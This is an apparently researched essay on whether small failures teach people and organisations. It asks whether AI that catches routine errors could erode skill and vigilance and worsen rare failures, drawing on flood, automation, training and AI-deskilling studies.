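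Two places did reduce the damage from a later, somewhat stronger flood, but at great expense. Germany and Austria spent about €3.6 billion on flood management after the Danube flood of 2002, and damage fell from €4 billion to €2.3 billion when the river rose even higher in 2013. Barcelona spent about €136 million on its drains and other structures, and damage fell from €33.6 million in a 1995 storm to €3.5 million in a 2018 one. The saving in one flood did not cover the cost in either case, although the works should help in later floods too. The first flood revealed weaknesses in both places, but each still had to find the money to address them.

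### Whether people move away from the river

If floods teach people to avoid risky land, building should slow down after a bad one. Collenteur, Moel and colleagues (2015) looked for this in the United States in *The failed-levee effect*. Nationally, they found that counties with more flood damage had faster population growth. Growing counties have more property to damage, so this doesn't mean that floods attract people. Along a stretch of the Mississippi that flooded in 1993, they found no significant relationship, though growth seemed to slow just after the flood and speed up a decade later.

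*Floodplains in the Anthropocene* (Mazzoleni, Mård and colleagues, 2021) compared countries' flood losses between 1990 and 2000 with their floodplain development over the next 15 years and found no clear overall relationship. In about 80% of the countries, the built-up area on floodplains grew faster than its earlier trend predicted. Built-up land even tended to expand more where yearly economic losses had risen most. In some countries, however, the number of people on floodplains fell after a long period of deadly floods.

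National figures may not show people leaving flooded areas, because others may have moved in elsewhere. Staying isn't always a failure to learn. Mazzoleni and colleagues cite earlier research in which poorly protected societies moved away from the river after a damaging flood, while well-protected ones strengthened their defences and came back. Both responded to the flood, but strengthening defences and returning can lead to the levee effect.

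People who move away after a flood may not stay away. Fanta, Šálek and Sklenicka (2019), in *How long do floods throughout the millennium remain in the collective memory?*, examined where people settled after historical floods and found that the memory had faded within two generations. A defence that holds for a century therefore outlasts the lessons of the flood that prompted it.

### Sitkin's case for small losses

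Organisations have some advantages over towns because they can keep records, investigate accidents and change their rules. The management scholar Sim Sitkin argued in *Learning Through Failure* (1992) that they should welcome some small losses. Success encourages people to repeat what worked and stop looking for problems. A large failure gets their attention, but it may make them defend themselves, look for someone to blame or cling to familiar routines. A small failure can make them curious without frightening them.

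Sitkin set five conditions for what he called an intelligent failure, and he did not claim that every small failure is useful. The action should be carefully planned, its outcome should be uncertain, and the failure should be modest in scale. People should act and respond to the result quickly, and they should know the field well enough to understand what happened.

A bakery chain that tries a new oven in one shop for a month could have an intelligent failure. If the bread burns, the loss is small and the bakers can probably work out why. Forgetting to order flour is also a small failure, but nobody planned it as a test, and the bakers may learn nothing from it beyond the need to order flour. By Sitkin's standard, most everyday slips are not intelligent failures. He argues that organisations learn from intelligent failures, but measuring whether they do is a separate task.

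### Rockets that failed

Peter Madsen and Vinit Desai tried to measure how organisations learn from failure in *Failing to Learn?* (2010), using the record of orbital rocket launches around the world. They found that an organisation's failures improved its later launches more than its successes did, and that the knowledge it gained from failures lasted longer. Organisations also learned more from large failures than from small ones, which counts against Sitkin's expectation that small failures would be especially useful for learning.

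A small failure on the space shuttle gave NASA a useful warning, but the agency responded on a large scale only after a disaster. In October 2002, a piece of insulating foam came off Atlantis's fuel tank during launch and hit one of the boosters. The mission succeeded, and NASA kept flying. Three months later, foam from Columbia's tank damaged its wing, and all seven astronauts died when the shuttle broke up on its return. NASA then grounded the fleet for more than two years while investigators and engineers worked through the causes.

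The launch results could partly reflect chance. Suppose 100 companies each launch two rockets, every rocket has a 50% chance of failing, and nobody learns anything. About 50 companies fail the first time, and about 25 of those fail again, so this group's failure rate falls from 100% to 50%. Among the 50 or so that succeed at first, the failure rate rises from zero to 50%. Comparing each company with its own earlier record would suggest that companies learn from failure and become careless after success, but both changes are due to chance. Victor Bennett and Jason Snyder warned in *The Empirics of Learning from Failure* (2017) that common methods in this field can show learning where there is none.

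That problem mainly affects the comparison of failure with success. It explains less well why large failures appear to teach more than small ones. A more likely explanation is that organisations investigate large failures more thoroughly. If so, small failures might teach as much when studied with equal care.

The result also measures learning per failure, without accounting for the damage each failure does. If an organisation learns three times as much from a large failure as from a small one, but the large failure does twenty times as much damage, small failures still produce more learning for the damage done. The launch study therefore gives managers no reason to prefer large failures, but it does undermine the assumption that organisations learn automatically from small ones.

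### Mistakes during training

The best evidence that people learn from small failures comes from error management training. Trainees practise a new skill with little guidance, and the trainer tells them to expect mistakes and learn from them. Someone learning a spreadsheet program, for example, might get a few basic instructions and a table to reproduce. In conventional training, she would follow exact steps that keep her from making mistakes.

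Nina Keith and Michael Frese combined 24 studies with 2,183 participants in *Effectiveness of Error Management Training* (2008). On average, error management training beat the alternatives by 0.44 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average trainee did better than about 67% of the comparison group. The benefit was larger after training than during it. On tasks quite different from those practised, it was 0.80 standard deviations, which would put the average trainee ahead of about 79%.

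Exploration may account for part of this benefit, since trainees who look for their own solutions see more of the program than those who follow instructions. Keith and Frese found that exploring and being encouraged to make errors both helped. Conditions were also unusually good for learning from errors, since the errors did no harm, trainees could usually see at once that something had gone wrong, and they had time to try again. The studies tested skills such as using software, so they provide little evidence about whether a working organisation learns from an error that costs it money.

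Encouragement may be essential to learning from mistakes. In experiments for *Not Learning From Failure* (2019), Lauren Eskreis-Winkler and Ayelet Fishbach asked people questions with only two possible answers, so learning that they were wrong revealed the right answer as surely as learning that they were right. Yet people who were wrong remembered less on a later test. The psychologists concluded that people stop paying attention because failure hurts their self-esteem. People learned as much from others' failures as from others' successes, which fits this explanation. A trainer who presents mistakes as a normal part of learning may make them hurt less.

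### How near misses make people bolder

A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. It should be a good way to learn about a danger, but people can also take it as proof that the danger is small.

Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley tested this in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008). In one task, people had to decide whether to drive a Mars rover through a dust storm that might damage it. Those who knew that the rover had come through earlier storms unharmed were more willing to take the risk. They had the same estimate of the chance of damage as everyone else, but it worried them less.

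Becoming slightly bolder after a near miss can be reasonable if the risk is uncertain. Suppose the chance of damage in a storm is either 40% or 10%, and you consider both equally likely, so your estimate is 25%. If the rover survives one storm, the lower figure becomes more likely, and your estimate should fall to 22%. One near miss justifies only this small change, and it justifies no change if you already know the risk.

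How people respond to a near miss also depends on how they describe it to themselves. In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (2012), Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin found that people became complacent if they saw a near miss as a disaster that did not happen, but not if they saw it as one that almost happened. For example, after a hurricane misses a town, residents might take the first view if they remember that their houses were fine, and the second if they remember that a tree fell a metre from the bedroom.

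Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley studied American airlines from 1990 to 2007 in *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near-Misses* (2016). The airlines became safer after accidents and after near misses in which the danger was obvious, but not after incidents that gave no clear sign of serious danger. Because aviation has strong safety rules and a long tradition of investigating incidents, many other industries probably learn even less from near misses that don't look dangerous.

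### When a small failure teaches

People and organisations can learn from a small failure only if someone who can act on it notices it. Anita Tucker and Amy Edmondson watched nurses at nine hospitals for *Why Hospitals Don't Learn from Failures* (2003). When something was missing, nurses usually worked around the problem and carried on. If a ward runs out of clean linen, a nurse can borrow some from the ward next door. Her skill and dedication get her patient a clean bed, but they can also prevent the hospital from learning, because the people who manage the linen supply never hear about the shortage. The other ward may now run out too.

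People must also identify the right cause, which is hard when it might be their own mistake. A study of 71 heart surgeons by Diwas KC, Bradley Staats and Francesca Gino, *Learning from My Success and from Others' Failure* (2013), found that surgeons improved more after their own successes than after their own failures, but learned more from colleagues' failures than colleagues' successes. The researchers suggest that people tend to blame bad luck for their own failures. A surgeon who does this has no reason to change anything, even if she remembers the operation well.

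An organisation must also survive a failure to use what it learned. SpaceX's first three attempts to reach orbit failed between 2006 and 2008, and the company was almost out of money when the fourth succeeded. It is now a famous example of learning from failure. We hear less about companies that went bankrupt before they could apply their lessons, which makes failure look more instructive than it is.

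Finally, the small failure has to resemble the large one closely enough for its lesson to apply. An explosion at BP's Texas City oil refinery killed 15 people in 2005. An independent panel led by former US secretary of state James Baker found that BP had taken declining rates of personal injury as a sign that its American refineries were under control. Most of those injuries came from accidents such as falls, which a company can prevent with handrails and better boots. Those measures don't stop a tower from overfilling with flammable liquid, which led to the explosion. Small leaks and ignored alarms would have been much better warnings of an explosion.

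These conditions can conflict. The less harm a failure does, the easier it is to overlook, and the less it may have in common with a disaster. Everyday mistakes will often not meet all the conditions, but a trainer can choose tasks that do.

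## The argument that absorbed errors store up larger failures

An AI system that prevents small failures might leave people less able to cope with a large one. The argument for this has five premises:

1. AI catches many routine errors before anyone feels their consequences.
2. Those errors would have taught people something, or kept them from relying too much on the AI.
3. Some failures still get past the AI.
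4. These failures do more damage than they would have done without the AI, because people rely on it more or have less skill.
5. The added damage is greater than the routine losses that the AI prevents.

The first four premises imply only that rare failures become more damaging. Without the fifth, total losses could still fall. Most writers who raise the worry argue that people trust AI too much or lose skill, but don't compare the resulting damage with the damage AI prevents by absorbing routine errors.

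### Operators left with the hardest cases

An early version of the argument concerned chemical plants and aircraft. In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Bainbridge (1983) observed that designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to a human operator. The operator may also have to take over when the automation fails. Something has probably gone wrong with the plant by then, so she needs more skill than usual, but the automation has left her with less practice. An experienced operator can bring a process to a new level smoothly and with few adjustments, while one who is out of practice overshoots, overcorrects, and can't easily tell whether the plant is malfunctioning or she has misjudged the controls.

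Watching the automation doesn't keep an operator in practice. Bainbridge cites research showing that even highly motivated people can't watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour if very little happens on it. Making operators write down the readings may not help, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. She also reports a concern that the automated plants of the time depended on operators who had once run them by hand, and that later operators would never acquire the same skills.

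AI now does some of this work. *Proving human fallback before AI runs the system* mentions a 35-day field test in which the companies Yokogawa and JSR let AI control part of a chemical plant. Separate safety systems still handle emergency shutdowns in deployments like this.

Two papers from 2026 extend the worry to whole institutions. Rohde (2026), in *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility*, describes how a company could lose its expertise without noticing. AI produces work that looks skilled, so managers conclude that they need fewer skilled people and hire fewer beginners. Output holds up for a while, but fewer and fewer employees understand the company's systems well enough to repair them. Rohde calls this "capability debt". Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, ask whether AI will make societies worse at noticing and correcting mistakes. Both papers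 propose a mechanism based on earlier research, but neither measures how often it occurs.

### Silent corrections and visible ones

AI can catch an error without hiding it. A spelling checker that underlines a word shows the writer the mistake, while one that changes the word automatically may not. A coding assistant that repairs a faulty line and explains the fault could teach a novice more than an evening spent trying to fix the script alone. The first premise therefore holds much better for some products than for others, and a designer can often choose which kind to build.

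But a visible correction teaches only people who pay attention to it. A programmer with a deadline may accept the repair and skip the explanation. Bainbridge raised a related doubt about computer displays. People remember information better when they have to think about what it means, so an operator might learn less about a plant from a display that spares her that thinking.

AI also makes mistakes, and these may cause as much trouble as the ones it catches would have. That would be a good reason not to use the AI, but people would still have plenty of failures to learn from. So the argument about absorbed errors applies mainly to AI that works well.

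### What the errors would have taught

A person can learn different lessons from her own mistakes than from an AI's. Suppose an AI checks the payments a clerk enters. If she types $19,000 instead of $1,900 and the money goes out, she learns to check the amounts. If the AI approves a payment to the wrong supplier, she learns not to trust it too much. She misses the first lesson if the AI catches her typing errors, and the second if the AI rarely fails.

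Kasneci and Kasneci are concerned mainly with trust. They use the term "calibration debt" for the gap between how much people rely on AI and how much they have independent reason to. Each satisfactory use can widen the gap, while severe failures may be too rare to narrow it. Suppose the AI wrongly approves one payment in 10,000. A clerk who handles 50 payments a day would wait 200 working days, on average, to see such a failure, and by then she may have stopped checking.

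Engineers have seen a similar problem in adaptive controllers, which adjust their model of a machine based on how the machine responds. During a long calm, the responses contain too little information to keep the model accurate, and control can suddenly fail. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) discusses this effect, which engineers call bursting. The violent swings that follow supply the missing information, but they may damage the machine first.

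People learn very little from many everyday errors, however, and sometimes they learn the wrong lesson. Military Times' *The military's fabled human in the loop for AI is dangerously misleading* (2026) describes the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine introduced in 1982. The machine displayed so many minor error messages that operators learned to dismiss them and carry on, and it severely burned several patients. Fewer false alarms might have made the operators more careful.

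A more serious objection is that AI can keep a record of the errors it catches. Suppose 40 clerks each mistype the same supplier's account number once a year. Each clerk sees only a trivial slip, but a log of corrections would show all 40, and the firm could then redesign the form. Without the AI, probably nobody would have connected the errors. The log also meets two of the conditions for learning from a small failure, since it can reach someone with the power to fix the problem and nobody has to suffer a loss first.

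Some organisations already learn without waiting for accidents. *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* (2018) describes "high-reliability organisations", which treat a lack of failures as a sign that they aren't looking hard enough for flaws. The failures they fear most are too rare for them to rely on experience. *Human Resilience in the AI Era* (2025) recommends channels through which staff can report unexpected AI behaviour, so that the whole organisation learns from what one person noticed.

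Logging weakens the second premise considerably, but it has two limits. The firm may learn from the log while the clerk still doesn't learn to check amounts, which matters if she ever has to work without the AI. The log also contains only the errors the AI caught, so a firm that studies it closely could become very good at preventing typing mistakes and still know nothing about the errors the AI misses.

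### What still gets past the AI

The best current models still make occasional mistakes on simple questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in 136 groups of four close variants. On a single try, the five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly. When a group counted as correct only if the model got every variant right on repeated tries, the same five averaged 86%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%.

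One wrong answer fails a whole group of questions, so the 86% does not mean that these models get 14% of simple questions wrong. The exam also overstates everyday failure rates, because the researchers built it only from questions that at least one of five models had answered wrongly at least once in four tries. About 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading images, so the results are less relevant to AI that checks text or code.

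Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, points out that a model with a small error rate on a single try can fail most tasks that have many steps. If each step independently has a 97% chance of success and nobody corrects any errors, a 23-step task will fail slightly more often than it succeeds (0.97²³ ≈ 0.496).

More encouragingly, the five best models scored 100% on the exam when one success in four tries was enough. They could do the tasks, but not every time, so asking a model the same question several times and comparing its answers would expose some of its mistakes.

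Jin and Lee (2025), in *Position*, argue that AI can never be free of catastrophic failures. They cite a theorem about systems that make at least two decisions in a row in a world with at least three possible states. For any such world, some set of mistaken beliefs would make a disastrous plan look best. Their conclusion is too strong, because a particular AI need not hold those beliefs. Still, the third premise requires only that some failures get through, and the theorem is a reason not to assume that tests have ruled them all out.

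Jin and Lee propose exposing AI to small, recoverable failures, mostly in simulations or on a small scale, so that it improves under stress. They call this approach "antifragile", a term from the writer Nassim Taleb. The argument about absorbed errors, however, concerns what people learn, and an AI could benefit greatly from such tests while its users became more complacent.

AI also improves, while a levee stays at the same height until somebody raises it. A company can replace an AI model within months, and the new one may catch errors that the old one missed. Cook's, Bainbridge's and Rohde's worries all depend partly on how good the automation is. Rohde cites a 2025 trial in which experienced programmers worked 19% more slowly with AI tools, although they thought they were faster. Coding tools have improved a great deal since then.

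A better AI can still fail, so improvement does not refute the third premise. But it fails less often, which makes it harder for its failures to outweigh its benefits. However, people may rely on a better AI for more important work, so each failure could do more harm.

### Why a later failure might be worse

The most similar formal argument concerns AI that grows more powerful. In *AI Safety*, Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024) imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet above the ground, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk would let her climb higher before she falls, so it would be kinder to refuse. The philosophers argue that a safety measure that delays the first serious AI failure could similarly make that failure worse, because the AI will be more powerful by then. They present this as a puzzle and invite readers to find the flaw.

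Cappelen and colleagues exempt ordinary safety measures, such as maintenance checklists for aircraft, because these don't obviously allow a danger to grow. An AI that corrects payments looks much like a checklist. It becomes more like the chalk if the firm responds by letting the AI approve larger payments or dismissing the people who could check them. The fourth premise therefore depends on what people do with the safety they gain. Cappelen and colleagues accept that checklists may have contributed to larger aircraft and deadlier crashes, but they think the benefits of air travel clearly outweigh this.

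Automation can also help people in an emergency. Bainbridge cites a study in which pilots using an autopilot planned less when outside conditions were abnormal, but planned more when the aircraft itself had an emergency, perhaps because the autopilot freed them to think. People may also protect their own skills. At one plant Bainbridge knew of, operators working at night would turn off the automation and run the process by hand unless a manager was there.

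Growing reliance and fading skill can make a failure worse in different ways. Most people could correct the models' miscount of mugs in *Humanity's First Exam* without any special skill, but they would have to check the answer. An operator, by contrast, can watch a failing chemical plant closely and still not know what to do. Reminding people to check the AI's work may help them catch errors like the miscount, but the operator needs practice.

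*The enrichment paradox* (Park, Kim and Han, 2026) presents a mathematical model in which better AI makes people more dependent and occasional AI failures preserve their skill. This result follows largely from assumptions about how people learn, forget and delegate, so experiments are needed to measure how much skill people really lose.

### When the added damage outweighs the savings

The fifth premise can be tested the same way as the claim that levees raise total losses. Suppose the clerks in a payments office make 500 routine mistakes a year, which cost $200 each, and one serious mistake every 20 years on average, which costs $400,000. The expected annual loss is $100,000 from routine mistakes plus $20,000 from serious ones, or $120,000. An AI then catches 95% of the routine mistakes, which reduces their cost to $5,000 a year.

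The AI's benefit disappears if serious mistakes come to cost $115,000 a year. How expensive each one must be depends on how often they happen:

| Effect of the AI on serious mistakes | Average time between them | Cost per mistake that cancels the benefit | Multiple of the original cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches half of them | 40 years | $4.6 million | 11.5 |
| No effect on how often they happen | 20 years | $2.3 million | 5.8 |
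| Makes them twice as frequent | 10 years | $1.15 million | 2.9 |

The fifth premise looks doubtful in this office. Even if complacency doubles the number of serious mistakes, total losses won't rise until each one also costs almost three times as much.

In a control room, by contrast, routine errors might cost $10,000 a year, while an accident costing $500 million might happen once in 1,000 years on average. The accident would then add $500,000 to the expected annual loss. An AI that eliminated every routine error would save $10,000 a year, but making the accident just 2% more likely would cancel that saving. The argument is therefore strongest where everyday errors are cheap and disasters are very expensive. Even there, an AI that made the accident slightly less likely would be worth having.

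Average results can hide this problem. AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* warns that frequent small benefits can come with an increased risk of rare catastrophes. A one-year trial in the control room would probably show fewer errors and no accidents, whether the AI had raised or lowered the risk of an accident.

It is also a mistake to judge a safety measure only by the size of the next failure. Cappelen and colleagues imagine a terrorist who plans to attack a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000, then a city of 400,000. If you can save only the village, the first attack will kill 30,000 people instead of 2,000, but saving the village is still right because 2,000 fewer people will die in total. They add that the choice is less clear if the attack on the village would have led the town to protect itself. Preventing a small failure can therefore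 raise total losses if that failure would have prevented a larger one, so the argument still depends on whether people would have learned from it.

### How AI compares with levees and fires

Few authors compare AI with levees or fire suppression. Cook (2018), in *The valley of medium reliability*, comes close with an example about flood insurance. People on a floodplain buy it because their mortgage lenders require it, and people on a mountaintop don't need it. Those in between are most at risk, because their homes could flood but haven't yet. Cook expects moderately reliable AI to be dangerous for the same reason. The example is about complacency, though, and doesn't address how levees change where people build.

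The You On AI Field Guide's *Fire Suppression*, a page on a book's companion website, applies the fire comparison to children who never have to struggle with difficult thinking, but gives no evidence that the effect occurs. An appendix to Jin and Lee's paper mentions prescribed fire as an example, but the paper is about making AI systems stronger. Little research therefore supports the comparison, and each of the four mechanisms needs its own check.

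A firm's growing reliance on AI closely resembles building behind a levee. As an AI makes fewer visible mistakes, the firm has reason to give it more work and to let more of its business depend on the result. The firm's exposure then rises even if the AI's failures stay the same. As with houses behind a levee, only the reliance caused by the AI's error-catching should count toward this effect, since a firm might also hand over work because AI is cheap. The AI case is worse in one respect, because thousands of firms may use the same model and a single flaw could affect all of them at once, whereas a levee protects a single stretch of land.

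Fuel buildup is the part of the wildfire comparison that fits AI least well. Putting out a fire leaves unburned wood in the forest to feed later fires, but when an AI corrects a wrong payment, nothing remains that would make the next wrong payment larger. A similar buildup can happen only if the AI hides a problem without removing its cause.

Bainbridge warned that automatic control can "camouflage" a failure in this way. Suppose a tank supplies 60 litres of water a minute to a factory, and an automatic valve can add up to 100 litres a minute to keep the level steady. The tank starts to leak, and every day the leak grows by 1 litre a minute. The valve opens wider to compensate, so the water level doesn't change for 40 days. Then the valve is fully open, the level starts to fall, and the operator discovers a leak of more than 40 litres a minute. Bainbridge proposed that the automation also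 monitor unusual movements, so in this case it would sound an alarm when the valve opened too far.

AI could do something similar in an office. If it quietly corrects the errors that a badly designed form produces, nobody fixes the form, and other procedures may come to depend on it. Code that no person has read could also contain flaws that interact later. But AI can search for such flaws too, so the number of hidden problems could shrink over time.

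The suppression bias applies only partly to AI. Firefighters stop mild fires more easily than severe ones, but AI doesn't necessarily catch minor errors more easily than serious ones. It may be better at catching common errors, because it has more examples to learn from. Occupational Health & Safety (2026) warns that companies using AI could prevent more minor injuries while missing the warning signs of fatal accidents, which often don't appear in general injury data. The remaining accidents would be more severe on average, even if no more people died. But AI might catch the worst errors more reliably than minor ones when the worst errors are also well known, such as a drug dose ten times too high.

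People who lose skills by relying on AI resemble residents behind a levee who forget how to prepare for a flood. Beginners may be more like new residents, who never learned. The argument could be stronger for AI than for levees, because many jobs require daily practice, whereas a household needs its flood skills only once every few years. Unlike a levee, however, AI can also teach.

### If AI comes to handle rare cases too

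The argument weakens as AI gets better at preventing serious failures. Suppose the AI in the payments office caught 99% of serious mistakes and 95% of routine ones. A serious mistake would then get through once in 2,000 years on average. It would have to cost $230 million to cancel the AI's benefit, which is 575 times its original cost and probably more than the office could lose. The clerks might be unable to handle that mistake, but total losses would almost certainly be lower. The Netherlands relies on flood defences in much the same way.

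Cook expects a system to be most dangerous when it works well enough for people to stop preparing for its failures but still fails fairly often. People distrust a very unreliable system and prepare for its failures, while a very reliable one seldom fails. Cook's example is satellite navigation, which became more dangerous when it was good enough for people to trust blindly, and then safer as it improved further.

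Bainbridge thought that the most successful automated systems might need the greatest investment in training, because their operators get so little practice. But for failures that unfold within seconds, she recommended a reliable automatic response, whatever it cost. If engineers couldn't provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought they shouldn't build the plant. As AI gets better at handling emergencies, there may be more jobs where a human backup adds little, as is the case with these very fast failures.

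Knowing when an AI has become that reliable is hard. To be 95% confident that it fails in fewer than one serious case out of 10,000, a tester would need about 30,000 serious cases in a row without a failure. The cases would also have to resemble those the AI will handle in use, and an office that has one serious mistake every 20 years can't collect enough of them from its own experience.

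## What AI help does to skill in people and organisations

People who hand a task over to AI usually do worse at it later without AI than people who did the work themselves. People who ask AI for explanations often lose little, and some learn more than they would have without it. The evidence on experienced professionals is mixed, and the link between skill loss and larger disasters is mostly untested.

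A drop in unaided performance can have several causes. The novice programmer whose assistant repairs her script writes less code, so she gets less practice. She also sees fewer of her own mistakes, so she learns less about what can go wrong. Or she may still have the skill but try less hard because she is used to having help. The argument about absorbed errors depends on her seeing fewer of her mistakes. Exercises could make up for missed practice even if she never made an error in them, and if she is only trying less hard, she hasn't lost the skill.

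### Students who practised with AI

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., 2024) reports an experiment with nearly a thousand Turkish high school students who were practising maths. One group could ask GPT-4 for anything, including the answer. Another used GPT Tutor, a version that gave hints designed by teachers, and a third had no AI. Compared with the group without AI, students with unrestricted GPT-4 did 48% better during practice but 17% worse in an exam taken without it. The students with GPT Tutor largely avoided this loss.

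The researchers think that students used GPT-4 as a "crutch". A student who copies an answer misses both the practice and the mistakes she would have made, while one who gets a hint still has both, so the experiment can't show which of the two matters. The exam also came soon after the practice, so it doesn't show how long the loss lasts.

A much larger study suggests that the effect can last for years. Strömberg, Lei and Wu (2026), in *The Generative AI Learning Penalty*, followed 26,811 Chinese students in grades 7 to 12 over 30 months as they took up AI at different times. After students started using AI, they scored 18% higher on homework and finished it 30% faster, but their scores in monthly closed-book exams fell by 20% within six months. Scores in the high school and college entrance exams fell by 18% and 24%, and the full loss took about two years to appear. However, the students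 chose when to start using AI, so some may have turned to it and fallen behind for the same reason, such as losing interest in school.

The losses were concentrated among the roughly 80% of AI users who did their homework exceptionally fast and scored highly on it, as if AI had done it for them. Strömberg and colleagues found only small losses among users who spent as long on homework as students without AI, so the losses seem to come from missed practice. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) reports a similar pattern on a commercial maths platform, where students spent less time on problems and learned less after ChatGPT came out. That study covers millions of answers but is also observational.

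Even brief use of AI can make people do worse on their own. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), participants worked through 12 maths problems with or without AI, then did three more without it. Those who had used AI solved 57% of the last three and skipped 20%, solving fewer and skipping more than the control group. People are unlikely to forget how to add fractions over 12 problems, so lower effort is the most likely cause.

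The gap may be smaller than it looks. The researchers removed people who couldn't solve basic fraction problems, but some people in the AI group could have used the AI to pass that check. More people also seem to have dropped out of the control group, and if they were the weaker ones, their leaving would have raised that group's average score.

### When AI helps people learn

Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found that access to AI helped students learn. They gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as carbon capture, and write an essay about it. They allowed AI in half the laboratory sessions, chosen at random. On a test without AI straight afterwards, students from those sessions scored 7.2 percentage points above the control group's 56.3%. A week later they were still 3.9 points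 ahead, and they wrote better essays without AI.

The students most often asked ChatGPT to explain concepts. They spent less time writing and more time reading and searching. Those who had the AI write for them submitted better essays on the day, but their advantage was gone a week later. This comparison is weak because only 9% of AI users worked this way, which is around seven students if the two groups were about equal in size, and because they chose their own way of working.

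The time limit may help explain why this result differs from those in schools. A student with a fixed 35 minutes can't use AI to finish early and do something else. Contractor and Reyes also told the students that their job was to learn, and paid them partly for how well they did. The tests had only five questions each. They covered knowledge of a topic, which students can get from a good explanation, while a skill such as debugging may need more practice.

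Other experiments from 2026 found neither a gain nor a loss in skill. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), players of a board game finished with an average of 27 of the 64 discs with AI help and 22 without it. Once the AI was gone, the groups did not reliably differ. Those who had done best with the AI tended to do worse alone, perhaps because they had relied on it most. They also rated their unaided play more highly than the control group did. Such overconfidence could be dangerous at work even if nobody has lost any skill.

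Making people more careful about when they ask AI for help seems to prevent loss of skill. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found that people used AI more on logic puzzles when asking for it cost them less, and that those who asked did worse once it was gone. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), feedback that prompted people to think about their use of AI brought their later unaided scores close to those of people who had never had AI. Good design avoided harm in this experiment but added no benefit, since the feedback did not raise scores above that level.

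### Programmers who fixed their own errors

The most direct evidence on lost contact with errors comes from an experiment at the AI company Anthropic. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with Trio, a code library that helps a program do several things at once. None of the programmers had used Trio before. Half of them had an AI assistant that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

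The AI group scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, or about 15% of the available marks, though the paper gives the gap as 17%. They did not finish significantly faster on average. The gap was widest on questions about debugging, the skill people need to check AI-written code.

Shen and Tamkin used screen recordings to count the errors each programmer met. The median was three without AI and one with it. Many of the errors were typing slips, which teach little. Others came from misunderstanding Trio, and programmers without AI met many more of these. For example, a programmer may define a function that has to wait for something and then forget to tell the program to wait for it. To fix this, she has to understand one of the ideas the quiz tested.

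This fits the idea that people learn from errors, but the programmers without AI also spent more time writing code. Because the experiment varied access to AI rather than exposure to errors, it can't separate the effect of making errors from the effect of extra coding. A fairer test would give two groups the same amount of coding and let only one make mistakes, much as researchers do with error management training.

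The ways people used the AI offer another clue:

| How they used the AI | People | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors | 7 | 65% |
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 35% |
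| Had it find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 24% |

The seven people who fixed their own errors did well, but the five who had the AI write code and explain it did at least as well. Working through errors and reading a good explanation may therefore both be good ways to understand Trio. The lowest scores came from people who passed their errors to the AI to solve. This is the closest match to absorbed errors in any of the experiments, because people saw the errors but the AI dealt with them. The groups are tiny, though, and weaker programmers may have been more likely to ask for that kind of help.

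The programmers were paid a flat fee and told to finish as fast as they could, so they had little reason to learn. Shen and Tamkin tested them within the hour. The AI tool was GPT-4o, a 2024 model that answered questions in a chat window. Shen and Tamkin expect newer tools, which do most of the coding, to reduce learning further. That is plausible, but their experiment didn't test it.

Outside the laboratory, too, AI seems to affect some people differently from others. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming website, from 2018 to 2025. Users whose practice showed stronger signs of AI use tended to improve more slowly, except those who had qualified for elite competitions. This may be because the best programmers use AI to supplement their practice, or because people who let AI replace practice rarely qualify.

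### Doctors who had used AI

Students and programmers in these studies mostly failed to learn something new. Losing an established skill is a different problem, and the best-known evidence for it comes from colonoscopy. A doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can draw a box on the screen around possible adenomas.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) reports on 19 doctors at four Polish centres who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. At the end of 2021 the centres began to use AI on some days. In colonoscopies done without AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients in the three months before this change and in 22.4% of 648 patients in the three months after. The 95% confidence interval for the drop is 1.6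 to 10.5 percentage points.

The mix of patients may have changed as well. On January 1, 2022, Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme, and the centres used the freed capacity to treat more people from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382, counting those done with AI. Budzyń and colleagues still found a decline after adjusting for the patients' age and sex, but they couldn't adjust for every difference between patients. They also had no record of how long the doctors spent looking, and busier doctors may look less carefully.

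The procedures with AI add to this doubt. In the later period, doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, a lower rate than they had achieved without it a few months earlier. Either the doctors got worse so quickly that the AI couldn't make up for it, or the later patients had fewer adenomas.

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) lists another, less persuasive objection, that the number of adenomas found per patient did not fall significantly. The number fell by about a fifth, from 0.54 to 0.43, but the study was too small to rule out chance. The finding on advanced adenomas, the kind most likely to become cancer, is more reassuring, because doctors found about 0.06 per patient in both periods. They found six cancers in the first period and eight in the second, too few to show a trend.

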